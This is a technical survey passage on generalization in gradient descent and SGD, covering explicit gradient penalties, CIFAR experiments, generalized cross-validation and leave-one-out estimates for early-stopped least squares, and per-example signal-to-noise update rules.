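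Two explicit penalties have been proposed for SGD. The first is the squared distance between each example's gradient and the average training gradient, averaged over the training set. The second is this squared distance for only the current step's example and is meant to control the term that SGD leaves. But if SGD picks examples at random, the second penalty has the same expected gradient as the first, so any advantage it has must come from its fluctuations from step to step or from the total strength of the penalties.

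Lan and colleagues tested the idea on three problems:

- In an artificial problem with two parameters, each training set was an average of 30 randomly drawn functions. All of them had a minimum at the same point, but random sampling could create other minima. SGD had an average test loss of 5.3, against about 11 and 14 for full-batch descent with and without constant noise. In one example, SGD avoided a deeper and wider false minimum where the functions disagreed.
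- In a sparse regression with 40 examples and 100 inputs, explicit penalties usually lowered the test loss of SGD. The best result with both penalties was 14% lower than the best with only the first.
- In a small convolutional network on the FashionMNIST images of clothing, they used a simplified second penalty that omits the average gradient. It lowered the average test loss over three random seeds, though strong penalties could raise it at high learning rates. Training took about 2.2 times as long.

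### Replacing minibatches by an explicit penalty

If the benefit of SGD comes from a penalty, full-batch descent with that penalty added to the loss should generalize as well as SGD does. Roberts suggested this in 2018. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tried it in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), using a ResNet-18 and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used random flips and crops of the images for both SGD and full-batch descent.

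| Training | Passes over the data | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| with longer training and a new schedule | 3000 | 3000 | 87.36% |
| and a limit on the gradient's length | 3000 | 3000 | 93.85% |
| and a penalty on blocks of 128, doubled learning rate | 3000 | 3000 | 95.54% |
| the same with blocks of 32 | 3000 | 3000 | 95.68% |

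Geiping and colleagues used the penalty that Smith and colleagues derived, the mean squared gradient over small blocks of examples. The blocks stayed fixed throughout training, so the penalty added no randomness.

Most of the original difference of 20 percentage points came from poor optimization. Longer training and the limit on gradient length together closed 18 points and brought the training loss close to SGD's. Only the remaining 2 points could come from implicit regularization. The penalty closed them only when the learning rate was also doubled. With the penalty at the original rate, accuracy reached at most 94.97%, and doubling the rate without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly. Adding the penalty to SGD itself made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already has the penalty's effect.

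To rule out random image changes as a source of useful noise, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered versions of each image before training and kept them fixed. On this enlarged dataset, full-batch descent reached 95.11% accuracy and SGD reached 95.20%. Without image changes, full-batch descent reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% at its standard settings and 90.07% after tuning. Simple random noise was a poor substitute for minibatches. In the original full-batch run, additive noise lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%.

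These results refute the claim that good generalization requires random batches, but they are compatible with Roberts's formula, which depends on the average drift, not on the randomness. SGD reached 95.70% accuracy both with and without replacement, so the differences Beneventano found between the two had no visible effect here.

Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tested explicit penalties on more datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 5120 as a stand-in for full-batch descent, and calculated the penalties on "micro-batches" of 128. One penalty was the squared gradient, another approximated the trace of the Fisher matrix, and a third used the gradients of the network's outputs in a random direction, without weighting them by the prediction errors. The table lists test accuracies in percent.

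| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Batches of 5120 | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| with gradient penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| with Fisher penalty | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |
| with output-gradient penalty | 90.46 | 66.41 | 26.07 | 92.08 |

The first two penalties recovered most or all of the lost accuracy on every dataset. The third recovered much less, so the weighting by prediction errors seems to matter.

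The formula predicts that the gradient penalty should lose its effect on larger micro-batches, because the variance makes up a smaller share of the squared gradient. Novack and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100, where micro-batches of 2560 gave 64.23% accuracy, worse than no penalty. But on Tiny-ImageNet the Fisher penalty still reached 37.71% at that size, so the breakdown was only partial. They also warn that positive results on CIFAR-10 often don't carry over to other datasets. An alternative method that borrows another optimizer's step lengths matched small-batch SGD on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

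Without an explicit penalty, very large batches can still do worse on test data than small or moderately large ones, even after careful tuning. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports that the difference can be substantial even when both runs take the same number of steps and the large-batch run reaches a lower training loss. In such a case the large-batch run has the larger gap, so poor optimization cannot explain its worse test performance.

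The advantage disappears when training does not reuse data. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained image and language models for a single epoch and found that small batches gave no implicit bias benefit and only reduced the compute per step. Without reuse, each new batch gives an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, so there is little overfitting for a penalty on gradient variance to prevent.

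## As many parameters as examples: the case of least squares

Takeuchi's formula and the step-by-step expansions keep terms of order $1/n$ and drop terms of order $1/n^2$. This is safe if the model stays the same while the training set grows. But many models have at least as many parameters as examples. The dropped terms contain sums over parameters, so for these models they can be as large as the terms we keep. We can calculate their size in linear regression.

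Let each example have $p$ inputs, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and a label $y=x\cdot w^*+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Gradient descent minimizes half the squared error, as before, but all errors and gaps in this section are in full squared error, so they are twice as large as they would be under the training loss.

At the population minimum, $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)=\sigma^2p$, so TIC gives a gap of $2\sigma^2p/n$. For ordinary least squares with $p<n-1$, the exact expected gap is

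$$\sigma^2\left(\frac pn+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

The second fraction expands to $p/n+p(p+1)/n^2+\dots$, so each further term is smaller by a factor of about $p/n$, not $1/n$. For 100 examples and $\sigma^2=1$:

| Parameters | Training error | Error on new data | Exact gap | TIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
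| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 1.80 |

TIC fails because it assumes that the training loss has the same curvature as the population loss. The population Hessian is the identity here. The training Hessian is $H_S=X^\top X/n$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. For large $n$, its eigenvalues spread from $(1-\sqrt{p/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$ by the Marchenko–Pastur law. With 90 parameters and 100 examples, this range is roughly 0.003 to 3.8, and label noise can push the fitted parameters far along the flattest directions. If $p>n$, at least $p-n$ eigenvalues are exactly zero.

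The one-step formula is still correct to first order in $\eta$, but $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose $p=2n$, $|w^*|^2=25$ and $\sigma^2=1$, and the run starts at $w=0$. Then $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ is about 52 for any large $n$, while $|G|^2=25$, so less than a third of the first-order improvement carries over to new data. For $\eta=0.1$, the first-order formula gives a gap of 10.4, and the $\eta^2$ correction of order $1/n$ lowers this to 9.4. The exact value is 8.36. The remaining difference of 1.04 comes from terms proportional to $(p/n)^2$, which the expansion treated as order $1/n^2$ and dropped.

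### Effective degrees of freedom

Collect the labels in a vector $y$. Starting from $w=0$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the residuals $y-Xw$ by $I-\eta XX^\top/n$. The fitted values after $t$ steps are therefore a matrix times the labels:

$$Xw_t=M_t\,y,\qquad M_t=I-\left(I-\frac{\eta}{n}XX^\top\right)^t.$$

$M_t$ depends on the inputs but not on the labels. Its trace is called the *effective degrees of freedom*:

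$$\mathrm{df}=\mathrm{tr}\,M_t=\sum_i\big[1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\big],$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $XX^\top/n$. The nonzero ones are also the nonzero curvatures of the training loss. This is the smooth parameter count that we obtained from the constant-Hessian formula, now with the curvatures of the training loss instead of the population loss. With a stable learning rate, it rises from zero to the smaller of $p$ and $n$ (if $X$ has full rank).

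### The covariance formula at fixed inputs

The degrees of freedom give an exact gap if new examples have the same inputs as the training examples and only the label noise is new. Let $\hat y_i$ be the fitted value for example $i$, and let $y_i'$ be a second label drawn at the same input. It has the same mean and variance as $y_i$ but is independent of $\hat y_i$. Expanding the squares gives

$$\mathbb{E}(y_i'-\hat y_i)^2-\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i).$$

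The gap is twice the covariance between a label and its own fitted value, so it measures how strongly each label pulls the fit towards itself. For gradient descent the covariance is $\sigma^2$ times the $i$-th diagonal entry of $M_t$, and averaging over examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]=\frac{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}}{n}.$$

This is exact for any $n$, $p$ and learning rate, even if the true relationship between inputs and labels is nonlinear. Colin Mallows's $C_p$ criterion adds the formula for least squares to the training error. Bradley Efron developed the covariance form for general fitting rules. If the noise is normal, the covariance equals $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\partial\hat y_i/\partial y_i]$ by Charles Stein's identity, even when the fitted values are not linear in the labels.

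For example, take 100 examples with 20 inputs each, scaled so that $X^\top X/n$ is the identity, with noise of variance 1 and $\eta=0.1$. After ten steps, each of the 20 directions contributes $1-0.9^{10}=0.651$ effective degrees of freedom, so the total is 13.0 and the gap is $2\times13.0/100=0.26$. If the labels are pure noise, the training error has fallen from 1 to 0.824 on average, and the error on new labels has risen to 1.085. Training to convergence would raise the degrees of freedom to 20 and the gap to 0.40.

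### New inputs

New data usually comes with new inputs. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (Sakata, 2022) calls the error on fresh labels at the training inputs "in-sample" and the error at new inputs "extra-sample". In the table for ordinary least squares, the TIC column equals the in-sample gap, and the "exact" column is the extra-sample gap. The two gaps nearly agree for 5 parameters but differ sixfold for 90.

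An error $\delta=w-w^*$ in the parameters adds $\delta^\top H_S\,\delta$ to the squared error at the training inputs and $\delta^\top H\,\delta$ at new ones. The second term can be far larger when $\delta$ lies in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. In the example with $p=2n$, gradient descent eventually fits every label. The training error is then 0, and the in-sample error is 2, the variance of the noise in the training labels plus that of the noise in new labels. The extra-sample error is 14.5, of which 12.5 comes from the half of $w^*$ outside the span of the training inputs, 1 from fitted noise and 1 from noise in the new labels.

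Sakata finds that $C_p$, TIC and leave-one-out estimates coincide when a model has few enough parameters, and that $C_p$ and TIC are inadequate when it has many. Removing an assumption from the derivation of TIC brings the estimate close to the leave-one-out error, and the corrected formula still requires fitting the model only once.

### Generalized cross-validation

Leave-one-out directly estimates the extra-sample error, but it requires $n$ separate fits. For some linear rules, including least squares and ridge regression (least squares with weight decay), there is a shortcut that needs only one. The leave-one-out residual equals the ordinary residual divided by $1-M_{ii}$, where $M$ is the matrix that produces the fitted values. *Generalized cross-validation* (GCV) simplifies this further by replacing each $M_{ii}$ with the average, $\mathrm{df}/n$:

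$$\text{GCV}=\frac{\text{training error}}{(1-\mathrm{df}/n)^2}.$$

Unlike $C_p$, GCV does not need the noise variance. For least squares with 50 parameters, 100 examples and a training error of 0.5, it estimates the test error as $0.5/0.5^2=2.0$, close to the exact 2.02.

GCV also works for ridge regression when $p$ grows in proportion to $n$. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, proves that GCV's largest error over a range of penalties, including zero and some negative values, tends to zero. The true relationship can be nonlinear if its mean squared deviation from linearity vanishes as $n$ grows. In simulations with 100 examples and up to 4000 inputs, ridge regression predicted about as well with the penalties GCV chose as with the best ones. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) extends GCV to repeated refitting, in which each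 new model trains on the previous model's predictions. The extended version tracked the test error as it fell and later rose over the rounds.

Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, prove that GCV does not work for gradient descent on least squares, even though gradient descent also produces fitted values $M_ty$ and stopping it early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. They assume independent standard normal inputs, a linear relationship and normal noise, which should favor GCV. They let $p/n$ approach a constant and the learning rate approach zero, with the total training time $\eta t$ fixed. At almost every training time, GCV does not converge to the true error.

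In their simulations with 3000 examples, $|w^*|=5$, noise variance 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, GCV deviated wildly from the true error with 6000 inputs. Their limiting formulas give the following values for $p=2n$ and the same signal and noise:

| Steps | df$/n$ | Training error | GCV | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 9.3 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
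| 500 | 0.967 | 0.030 | 27.8 | 14.4 |
| 1000 | 0.993 | 0.0020 | 46.7 | 14.5 |

GCV is slightly too low at first, crosses the true error near step 100, and then grows without limit, while the true error settles at 14.5. (The main text of Patil and colleagues implies a final error of 26, but their detailed formula gives 14.5.) Stopping at the minimum of GCV would be too early, although here it would increase the true error only slightly.

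When there are fewer inputs than examples, gradient descent converges to ordinary least squares, so GCV becomes accurate again at convergence. With $p=n/2$ and the same signal and noise, GCV gives 3.8 after 200 steps, when the true error is 4.6, and both tend to 2 as training continues.

### Why the shortcut fails for gradient descent

The leave-one-out shortcut for ridge regression replaces the label of example $i$ with the prediction of the model fitted without it. Refitting with this label included gives the same model, because that model already has zero loss on example $i$. Patil and colleagues show that this fails for gradient descent, because the replacement label also affects earlier steps, when the leave-one-out run made different predictions. To reproduce that run, we have to change the label at every step to match the run's current prediction.

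For two coin tosses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, one step from $w=0$ with $\eta=\tfrac12$ gives $w=(y_1+y_2)/4$. Dropping $y_1$ from the sum gives $y_2/4$. The shortcut instead replaces $y_1$ with a label $u$ that the run reproduces. Solving $u=(u+y_2)/4$ gives $u=y_2/3$. But the prediction before the step in the leave-one-out run is 0, and replacing $y_1$ with 0 gives the correct $y_2/4$.

For one step on any least-squares problem, the exact relation is

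$$\text{leave-one-out residual}=\text{residual after the step}+\frac{\eta|x_i|^2}{n}\times\text{residual before the step},$$

if the leave-one-out run keeps the factor $1/n$ in its updates. Example $i$ influenced the parameters through its residual *before* the step, so the correction must contain that residual. GCV instead enlarges the residual left afterwards. In the problem with $p=2n$ and $\eta=0.1$, the factor $\eta|x_i|^2/n$ is about 0.2. After one step, the training error is 13.4 and the true error is 21.8. Adding 0.2 times the initial residuals gives 21.8, whereas GCV divides the new residuals by 0.8 and gives 21.0.

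### Leave-one-out along the whole path

Actual leave-one-out does not have this problem. Patil and colleagues prove that its largest error over the run tends to zero as $n$ and $p$ grow together. Stopping at the step with the smallest leave-one-out error is therefore asymptotically as good as stopping at the true best step. The inputs may be correlated, and the true relationship may be nonlinear if it does not change too steeply. The noise and the entries from which the inputs are built must have light tails, like those of a normal distribution. The total training time must stay bounded, and the number of steps must grow more slowly than $n/(\log n)^{3/2}$.

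The leave-one-out errors also give prediction intervals. One simulation used 2500 examples, 5000 inputs, a nonlinear relationship and heavy-tailed noise, a setting the theorem does not cover. The intervals contained close to the intended share of new labels throughout the run.

Leaving out larger groups takes less compute but introduces a bias when $p$ is comparable to $n$. Litman and Guo prove that, for any model and optimizer, the cross-validation loss with $k$ examples left out at a time equals, on average, the population loss of a model trained on $n-k$ examples. For least squares with 50 parameters and 100 examples, the true error is 2.02. The average cross-validation estimate is 2.04 when leaving out one example at a time, 2.28 when leaving out ten, and 2.72 when leaving out twenty.

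When $p$ is close to $n$, rerunning $t$ steps of gradient descent $n$ times, leaving out a different example each time, takes on the order of $n^3t$ operations. Patil and colleagues derive an exact recursion that takes about $n^3+n^2t+nt^2$. For 3000 examples and 1000 steps, the recursion takes about 700 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. It still requires all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the training Hessian, and they consider computing these prohibitive for large problems.

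### Estimating the error from past residuals

A cheaper method extends the one-step correction to a whole run. Bellec and Tan (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, estimate the error on new data as the mean square of a weighted sum of all residuals so far. Write $r_s=y-Xw_s$ for the residuals after $s$ steps. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the sum is

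$$r_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\mathrm{tr}\big[(I-\eta H_S)^{t-1-s}\big]\,r_s .$$

An example's residual at step $s$ moved the parameters towards fitting its label, and each later step multiplies that change by $1-\eta\lambda$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. The trace sums what remains over all directions. If $p>n$, the change never shrinks in the directions with zero curvature, so old residuals keep a weight of at least $\eta(p-n)/n$. GCV loses this information because it uses only the latest residuals, which may be almost zero.

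For correlated inputs, these weights would require the population covariance, so Bellec and Tan derive other weights that need only the training data. Assuming normal inputs and noise, they prove that the error of the estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed number of steps. In a simulation with 1200 examples and 1500 correlated inputs, the true error was lowest at iteration 8 of 3000 and then rose quickly. The estimate followed the true error closely and reached its minimum at the same iteration.

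A suitable ridge penalty can remove the need to stop training early. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) proves that, with a well-chosen penalty and learning rate, the error on new data falls at every step.

Tan and Bellec (2024), in *Estimating Generalization Performance Along the Trajectory of Proximal SGD in Robust Regression*, extend the estimate to SGD that reuses examples and to losses that limit the effect of outliers. Extending the earlier weights directly gave inaccurate estimates for batches of a tenth of the data, so they calculate the weights partly from examples outside the current batch. In tests with 10,000 examples, 5000 or 12,000 inputs, batches of 2000 and noise of infinite variance, the estimates stayed close to the true error for all 100 steps. But the proof covers only about $\log n/\log\log n$ steps for $n$ examples, or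 roughly 4 steps for 10,000 examples, because its error bound grows like $T^T$ with the number of steps $T$.

These methods estimate the error of a particular run. *Stochastic Gradient Flow Dynamics of Test Risk and its Exact Solution* (Veiga, Remizova and Macris, 2024) instead calculates how much minibatch noise changes the average test error over time at small learning rates. The paper's formula agreed well with simulated SGD for a simple linear model with normal inputs.

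Ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly to regression losses with kinks, such as the absolute error. *Generalization Error Estimation for Primal-Dual Algorithms in Non-Smooth Regression* (Tan and Bellec, 2026) studies algorithms for such losses that update the parameters along with a second set of variables, one per example. The correction is a weighted sum of past values of these variables. If the covariance of the inputs is known, the proven bound on the estimate's error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. With weights calculated from the training data alone, the proven rate is $n^{-1/4}$, which Tan and Bellec do not expect to be the best possible. The estimates were accurate over 300 iterations with 2000 examples. For one combination of loss and penalty, they also prove that the method works for inputs that are not normally distributed.

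*Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) extends the approach from linear models to networks with several layers, where the loss is not convex. It derives an estimate of the generalization error during full-batch training. The theory assumes labels that depend on a single linear combination of the inputs, plus noise, but it can be generalized to several combinations and to SGD with batches that are a fixed fraction of the data.

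## Estimating the bias from per-example gradients and correcting for it

The estimators for least squares rely on every step being a linear operation on the labels, which is not the case for neural networks. But for any model, the gradients of the individual examples in one batch are enough to estimate how much the generalization gap grows in a single step.

### Leaving out the self-pairs

Let $g_1,\dots,g_b$ be the gradients of $b$ independent examples, at parameters chosen without using those examples, and let $\bar g$ be their average. The obvious estimate of $|G|^2$ is $|\bar g|^2$. It is too high by $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/b$ on average, because squaring the average multiplies each gradient by itself as well as by the others. Averaging over pairs of different examples removes the bias:

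$$\frac{1}{b(b-1)}\sum_{a\neq c}g_a\cdot g_c=|\bar g|^2-\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B}{b-1},$$

where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the gradients within the batch, with division by $b$. The right-hand side follows from subtracting the self-products $\sum_a|g_a|^2=b|\bar g|^2+b\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B$ from the full sum $b^2|\bar g|^2$.

Take a model with one parameter and four examples with gradients 3, 1, −1 and 1. Their average is 1, so the naive estimate is 1. Their variance is 2, and the corrected estimate is $1-2/3=1/3$. We get the same number by treating each example in turn as a test example for a step on the other three:

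| Gradient of the example | Average gradient of the other three | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 5/3 | −5/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/3 |

To first order, a step on all four examples lowers their loss by $\eta$, while a step on three lowers the loss on the fourth by $\eta/3$ on average. The difference, $2\eta/3$, is an unbiased estimate of the gap that one step creates with a training set of four. For a training set of $n$ examples, the estimated gap from the same gradients is $\tfrac83\eta/n$, since the unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is $\tfrac{b}{b-1}\cdot2=\tfrac83$.

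The corrected estimate can be negative, even though $|G|^2$ cannot. For example, changing the second gradient from 1 to −1 gives −2/3. When $G=0$, an unbiased estimate must average to zero, so it can be positive on some samples only if it is negative on others.

For independent examples, the variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{4\,G^\top\Sigma G}{b}+\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{b(b-1)}.$$

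In the earlier numerical example, with $|G|^2=0.04$, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=50$ and 1000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.11 if all the gradient variance lies along $G$, which makes the estimate useless. If the variance is spread evenly over 10,000 directions, the standard deviation is about 0.001. So one batch can give a quite precise estimate of the total for a large network but very little information about any single parameter.

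### What the measurement costs

Ordinary backpropagation returns only the average gradient. Storing a separate gradient for each of 128 examples in a network with 100 million parameters would take about 51 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

Usually we need only the sum of the squared per-example gradients for each parameter. In a fully connected layer, an example's gradient for one weight is the weight's input times the error at its output. We can therefore get the sums for the whole layer with one extra matrix multiplication, of the squared inputs by the squared errors. Convolutions and transformers use each weight at many positions and add up the contributions before squaring, so this shortcut does not apply directly. Litman and Guo estimate that computing exact per-example variances takes one extra backward pass per step.

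Splitting the batch in half and taking the inner product of the two average gradients requires even less computation. The four gradients above can be split in half in three ways, which give inner products of 0, 1 and 0, and the average is again 1/3. When $G=0$ and the batch is large, the estimate from a single split has a standard deviation about 41% higher than that of the average over all pairs of examples. With eight groups, it is only 7% higher. Using groups is algebraically equivalent to the comparison of two batch sizes that measures the noise scale, with the groups as the small batches.

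### Signal and noise in each parameter

Liu and colleagues connect their one-step generalization ratio, $R$, to the signal-to-noise ratio of each parameter, $r_j=G_j^2/\Sigma_{jj}$. When a step updates parameter $j$, the fraction of the improvement that carries over to new data is $r_j/(r_j+1/n)$. If $W_j$ is the parameter's share of the total fall in training loss, then

$$R=\sum_jW_j\,\frac{r_j}{r_j+1/n}=1-\frac1n\sum_j\frac{W_j}{r_j+1/n}.$$

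Suppose $n=100$ and two parameters both have gradient variance 1, with squared mean gradients of 0.04 and 0.001. Then 80% of the improvement in training loss from the first parameter carries over to test loss, compared with 9% for the second. The first accounts for 82% of the fall in training loss, so 67% of the whole step's improvement carries over.

Liu and colleagues also asked why deep networks keep $r_j$ high. When they trained networks on CIFAR images, the average ratio rose early in training and stayed high. With random labels it stayed low throughout, although the training loss went to zero in both cases. With real labels, the share of examples whose gradients agreed in sign on a given parameter rose from about 50% to 56%.

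They used a small regression to trace the rise to feature learning. A network with 20 hidden units learned the product of two inputs from 200 examples. When they froze the first layer, so that the network could only reweight random features, the average ratio in the second layer fell at the start and stayed low. When they trained both layers, the ratio rose, and some hidden units became much better predictors of the target. One unit's correlation with the target rose from 0.11 to 0.44.

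The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. A larger weight on a feature strengthens the gradient that improves the feature in earlier layers, and a better feature strengthens the average gradient on the weight. The loop works for weights whose sign is opposite to that of their average gradient, since gradient descent makes these weights grow in magnitude. In an MNIST model, nearly 80% of the largest tenth of weights had a sign opposite to that of their average gradient.

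For these curves, Liu and colleagues divided the squared average training gradient by the variance without removing the self-pairs. As a result, a parameter with no signal has a measured ratio of about $1/n$ at fresh parameters, the level at which half its improvement would carry over. This bias is small compared with the ratios of well-trained features, but it matters when deciding which parameters to update.

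### Opposite uses of the same ratio

One line of work applies the ratio to domain generalization, where a model trains on images from several sources, such as photographs and cartoons, and must classify images from a source it has never seen. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* builds on a 2023 method by Michalkiewicz and colleagues that holds back parameters with a *high* signal-to-noise ratio. Holding them back can help because agreement between examples is evidence of signal only if new examples come from the same distribution. Here, the training images may share a shortcut, such as a typical background, that the new source lacks.

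The newer method, an optimizer named GENIE, multiplies the gradient of each parameter by

$$p_j=\frac{r_j+1/n}{G_j^2+\Sigma_{jj}/n}.$$

The aim is to stop a few parameters from dominating. The denominator equals $\Sigma_{jj}(r_j+1/n)$, so the factor is $1/\Sigma_{jj}$. This is the diagonal version of Roberts's 2018 suggestion to multiply the gradient by the inverse of its covariance.

This factor can give a lower one-step ratio than SGD, although the paper claims it never does. For example, with $n=100$, suppose one parameter has $r=0.1$ and variance 10, and another has $r=0$ and variance 0.1. SGD has a ratio of 0.91 and the new factor gives 0.83, because it boosts the parameter that has no signal. A high ratio is also not a sufficient goal, since an optimizer could maximize it by updating only the parameter with the highest $r_j$.

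The software also differs from the formula. It drops the $1/n$ and multiplies the running average gradient $m$ by two factors. The first is $m^2/v$, where $v$ is the running average of the squared gradient, and the second is close to 1 when the variance is well below 1. This shrinks updates whose signal is weak compared with their noise, whereas the formula's factor depends only on the noise. The software then adds random noise and randomly skips some updates.

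The tests used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and five standard collections of images. The table gives accuracy in percent on unseen sources. SAM and FAD are optimizers designed to find flat minima. The results for all methods except GENIE come from an earlier study that used the same protocol.

| Collection | Adam | SAM | FAD | GENIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
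| VLCS | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 80.7 |
| OfficeHome | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.4 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 52.0 |
| DomainNet | 43.0 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 |

Most of GENIE's lead over FAD comes from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, and FAD was slightly better on two of the other four datasets. On PACS, the gradient factor alone raised accuracy from 84.2% to 87.4%, and all three components together reached 88.4%. Adding only the noise or only the skipping to the gradient factor lowered accuracy.

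On VLCS, GENIE had a measured one-step ratio closer to 1 than the other optimizers did. SAM had a poor ratio but still beat Adam on unseen sources. The ratio therefore does not rank optimizers reliably in this setting, where the test images also violate the assumption behind it.

### Updating only where examples agree

Litman and Guo go the other way and hold back parameters with a *low* signal-to-noise ratio. They start from the leave-one-out step in the table above. If the optimizer multiplies the gradient of parameter $k$ by $q_kp_k$, where $p_k$ is its usual factor and $q_k$ is between 0 and 1, the average fall in loss on the omitted example is

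$$\eta\sum_kq_kp_k\left[\mu_k^2-\frac{\sigma_k^2}{b-1}\right]+O(\eta^2),$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of that parameter's gradients in the batch. The bracket is the corrected estimate of $G_k^2$. To make the sum as large as possible, set $q_k=1$ where the bracket is positive and $q_k=0$ elsewhere. The rule thus updates a parameter only if

$$\mu_k^2>\frac{\sigma_k^2}{b-1}.$$

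A parameter with gradients 3, 1, −1 and 1 passes, since the squared mean is 1 and the threshold is $2/3$. With gradients 3, −1, −1 and 1, the squared mean is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.92, so the parameter isn't updated.

The rule is part of a larger theory about which errors affect test predictions. Litman and Guo split the directions in which the training outputs can change into a "signal channel", where training moved the outputs, and a "reservoir", where it never did. They prove that error in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. The result is exact even when the tangent kernel changes a lot during training, as in one of their experiments, where its relative change peaked at 4.8.

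However, the reservoir contains only errors that the network has not fitted. Once a network fits every noisy label, all of that noise has passed through the signal channel, and the theorem gives no protection against it. For noise in this channel, Litman and Guo argue that minibatch SGD accumulates true signal in proportion to training time $T$, while the random part of the updates grows only like $\sqrt T$. But their bound for a noise direction also contains a term of order $T/\sqrt n$, so with a fixed training set, memorization can also grow linearly in time, though more slowly than signal. The update rule is meant to deal with this remaining noise.

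### Is the rule right about the population loss?

Litman and Guo describe their objective as an exact population-risk objective that needs no validation data. The leave-one-out calculation is unbiased if the factors $q_k$ are fixed before drawing the batch. But the rule sets them using that same batch, which brings back the selection effect that biases the training loss.

If a parameter's population gradient is zero, no update to it can improve the population loss to first order. With a large batch and roughly normal noise, the squared mean still exceeds the threshold in 32% of batches, the ones with the largest sampling errors. These batches account for 80% of the fall in batch loss that the parameter would produce without the rule. The maximized objective gives an average improvement of $0.48\,\eta p_k\sigma_k^2/b$, but the true value is zero.

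A second difficulty is that skipping parameters cannot help to first order, because updating parameter $k$ on a fresh batch lowers the population loss by $\eta p_kG_k^2$ on average, which is never negative. With symmetric, bell-shaped noise, even the skipped updates would have lowered the population loss slightly on average.

The benefit has to come from the next order in the learning rate, where noise does damage in curved directions. For plain SGD and a single parameter with curvature $\lambda$, deciding in advance to update it lowers the expected population loss if

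$$\frac{G_k^2}{\Sigma_{kk}/b}>\frac{\eta\lambda}{2-\eta\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is 1 when $\eta\lambda=1$, which matches Litman and Guo's cutoff. At $\eta\lambda=0.1$ it is only 0.05, so their cutoff would skip many useful updates. They say that a parameter below the cutoff can raise the population loss for some curvature, and this is true at a curvature of $1/\eta$. They call this a first-order increase, but curvature enters only through the $\eta^2$ term.

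### Reused data turns the rule into a threshold

The leave-one-out argument also needs a batch that is independent of everything the optimizer has done. Litman and Guo acknowledge that this fails from the second epoch onward. They bound the error by a multiple of the total variation distance between a repeated batch and a fresh one. But the bound is no help if the history reveals which examples were in the training set and the data are continuous, because the distance is then 1, its maximum.

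In the mean-estimation problem with variance 1, suppose we run full-batch gradient descent from $w=0$ on 100 examples, applying the rule at every step with a small learning rate. The training gradient is the distance from $w$ to the training average, and the threshold is one standard error, 0.1. The run therefore stops when $w$ is 0.1 short of the training average, and if the average is within 0.1 of zero, $w$ stays at zero. Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding.

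| True mean | Expected gap, ordinary | Expected gap, with rule | Excess population loss, ordinary | Excess population loss, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0032 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| Far from 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

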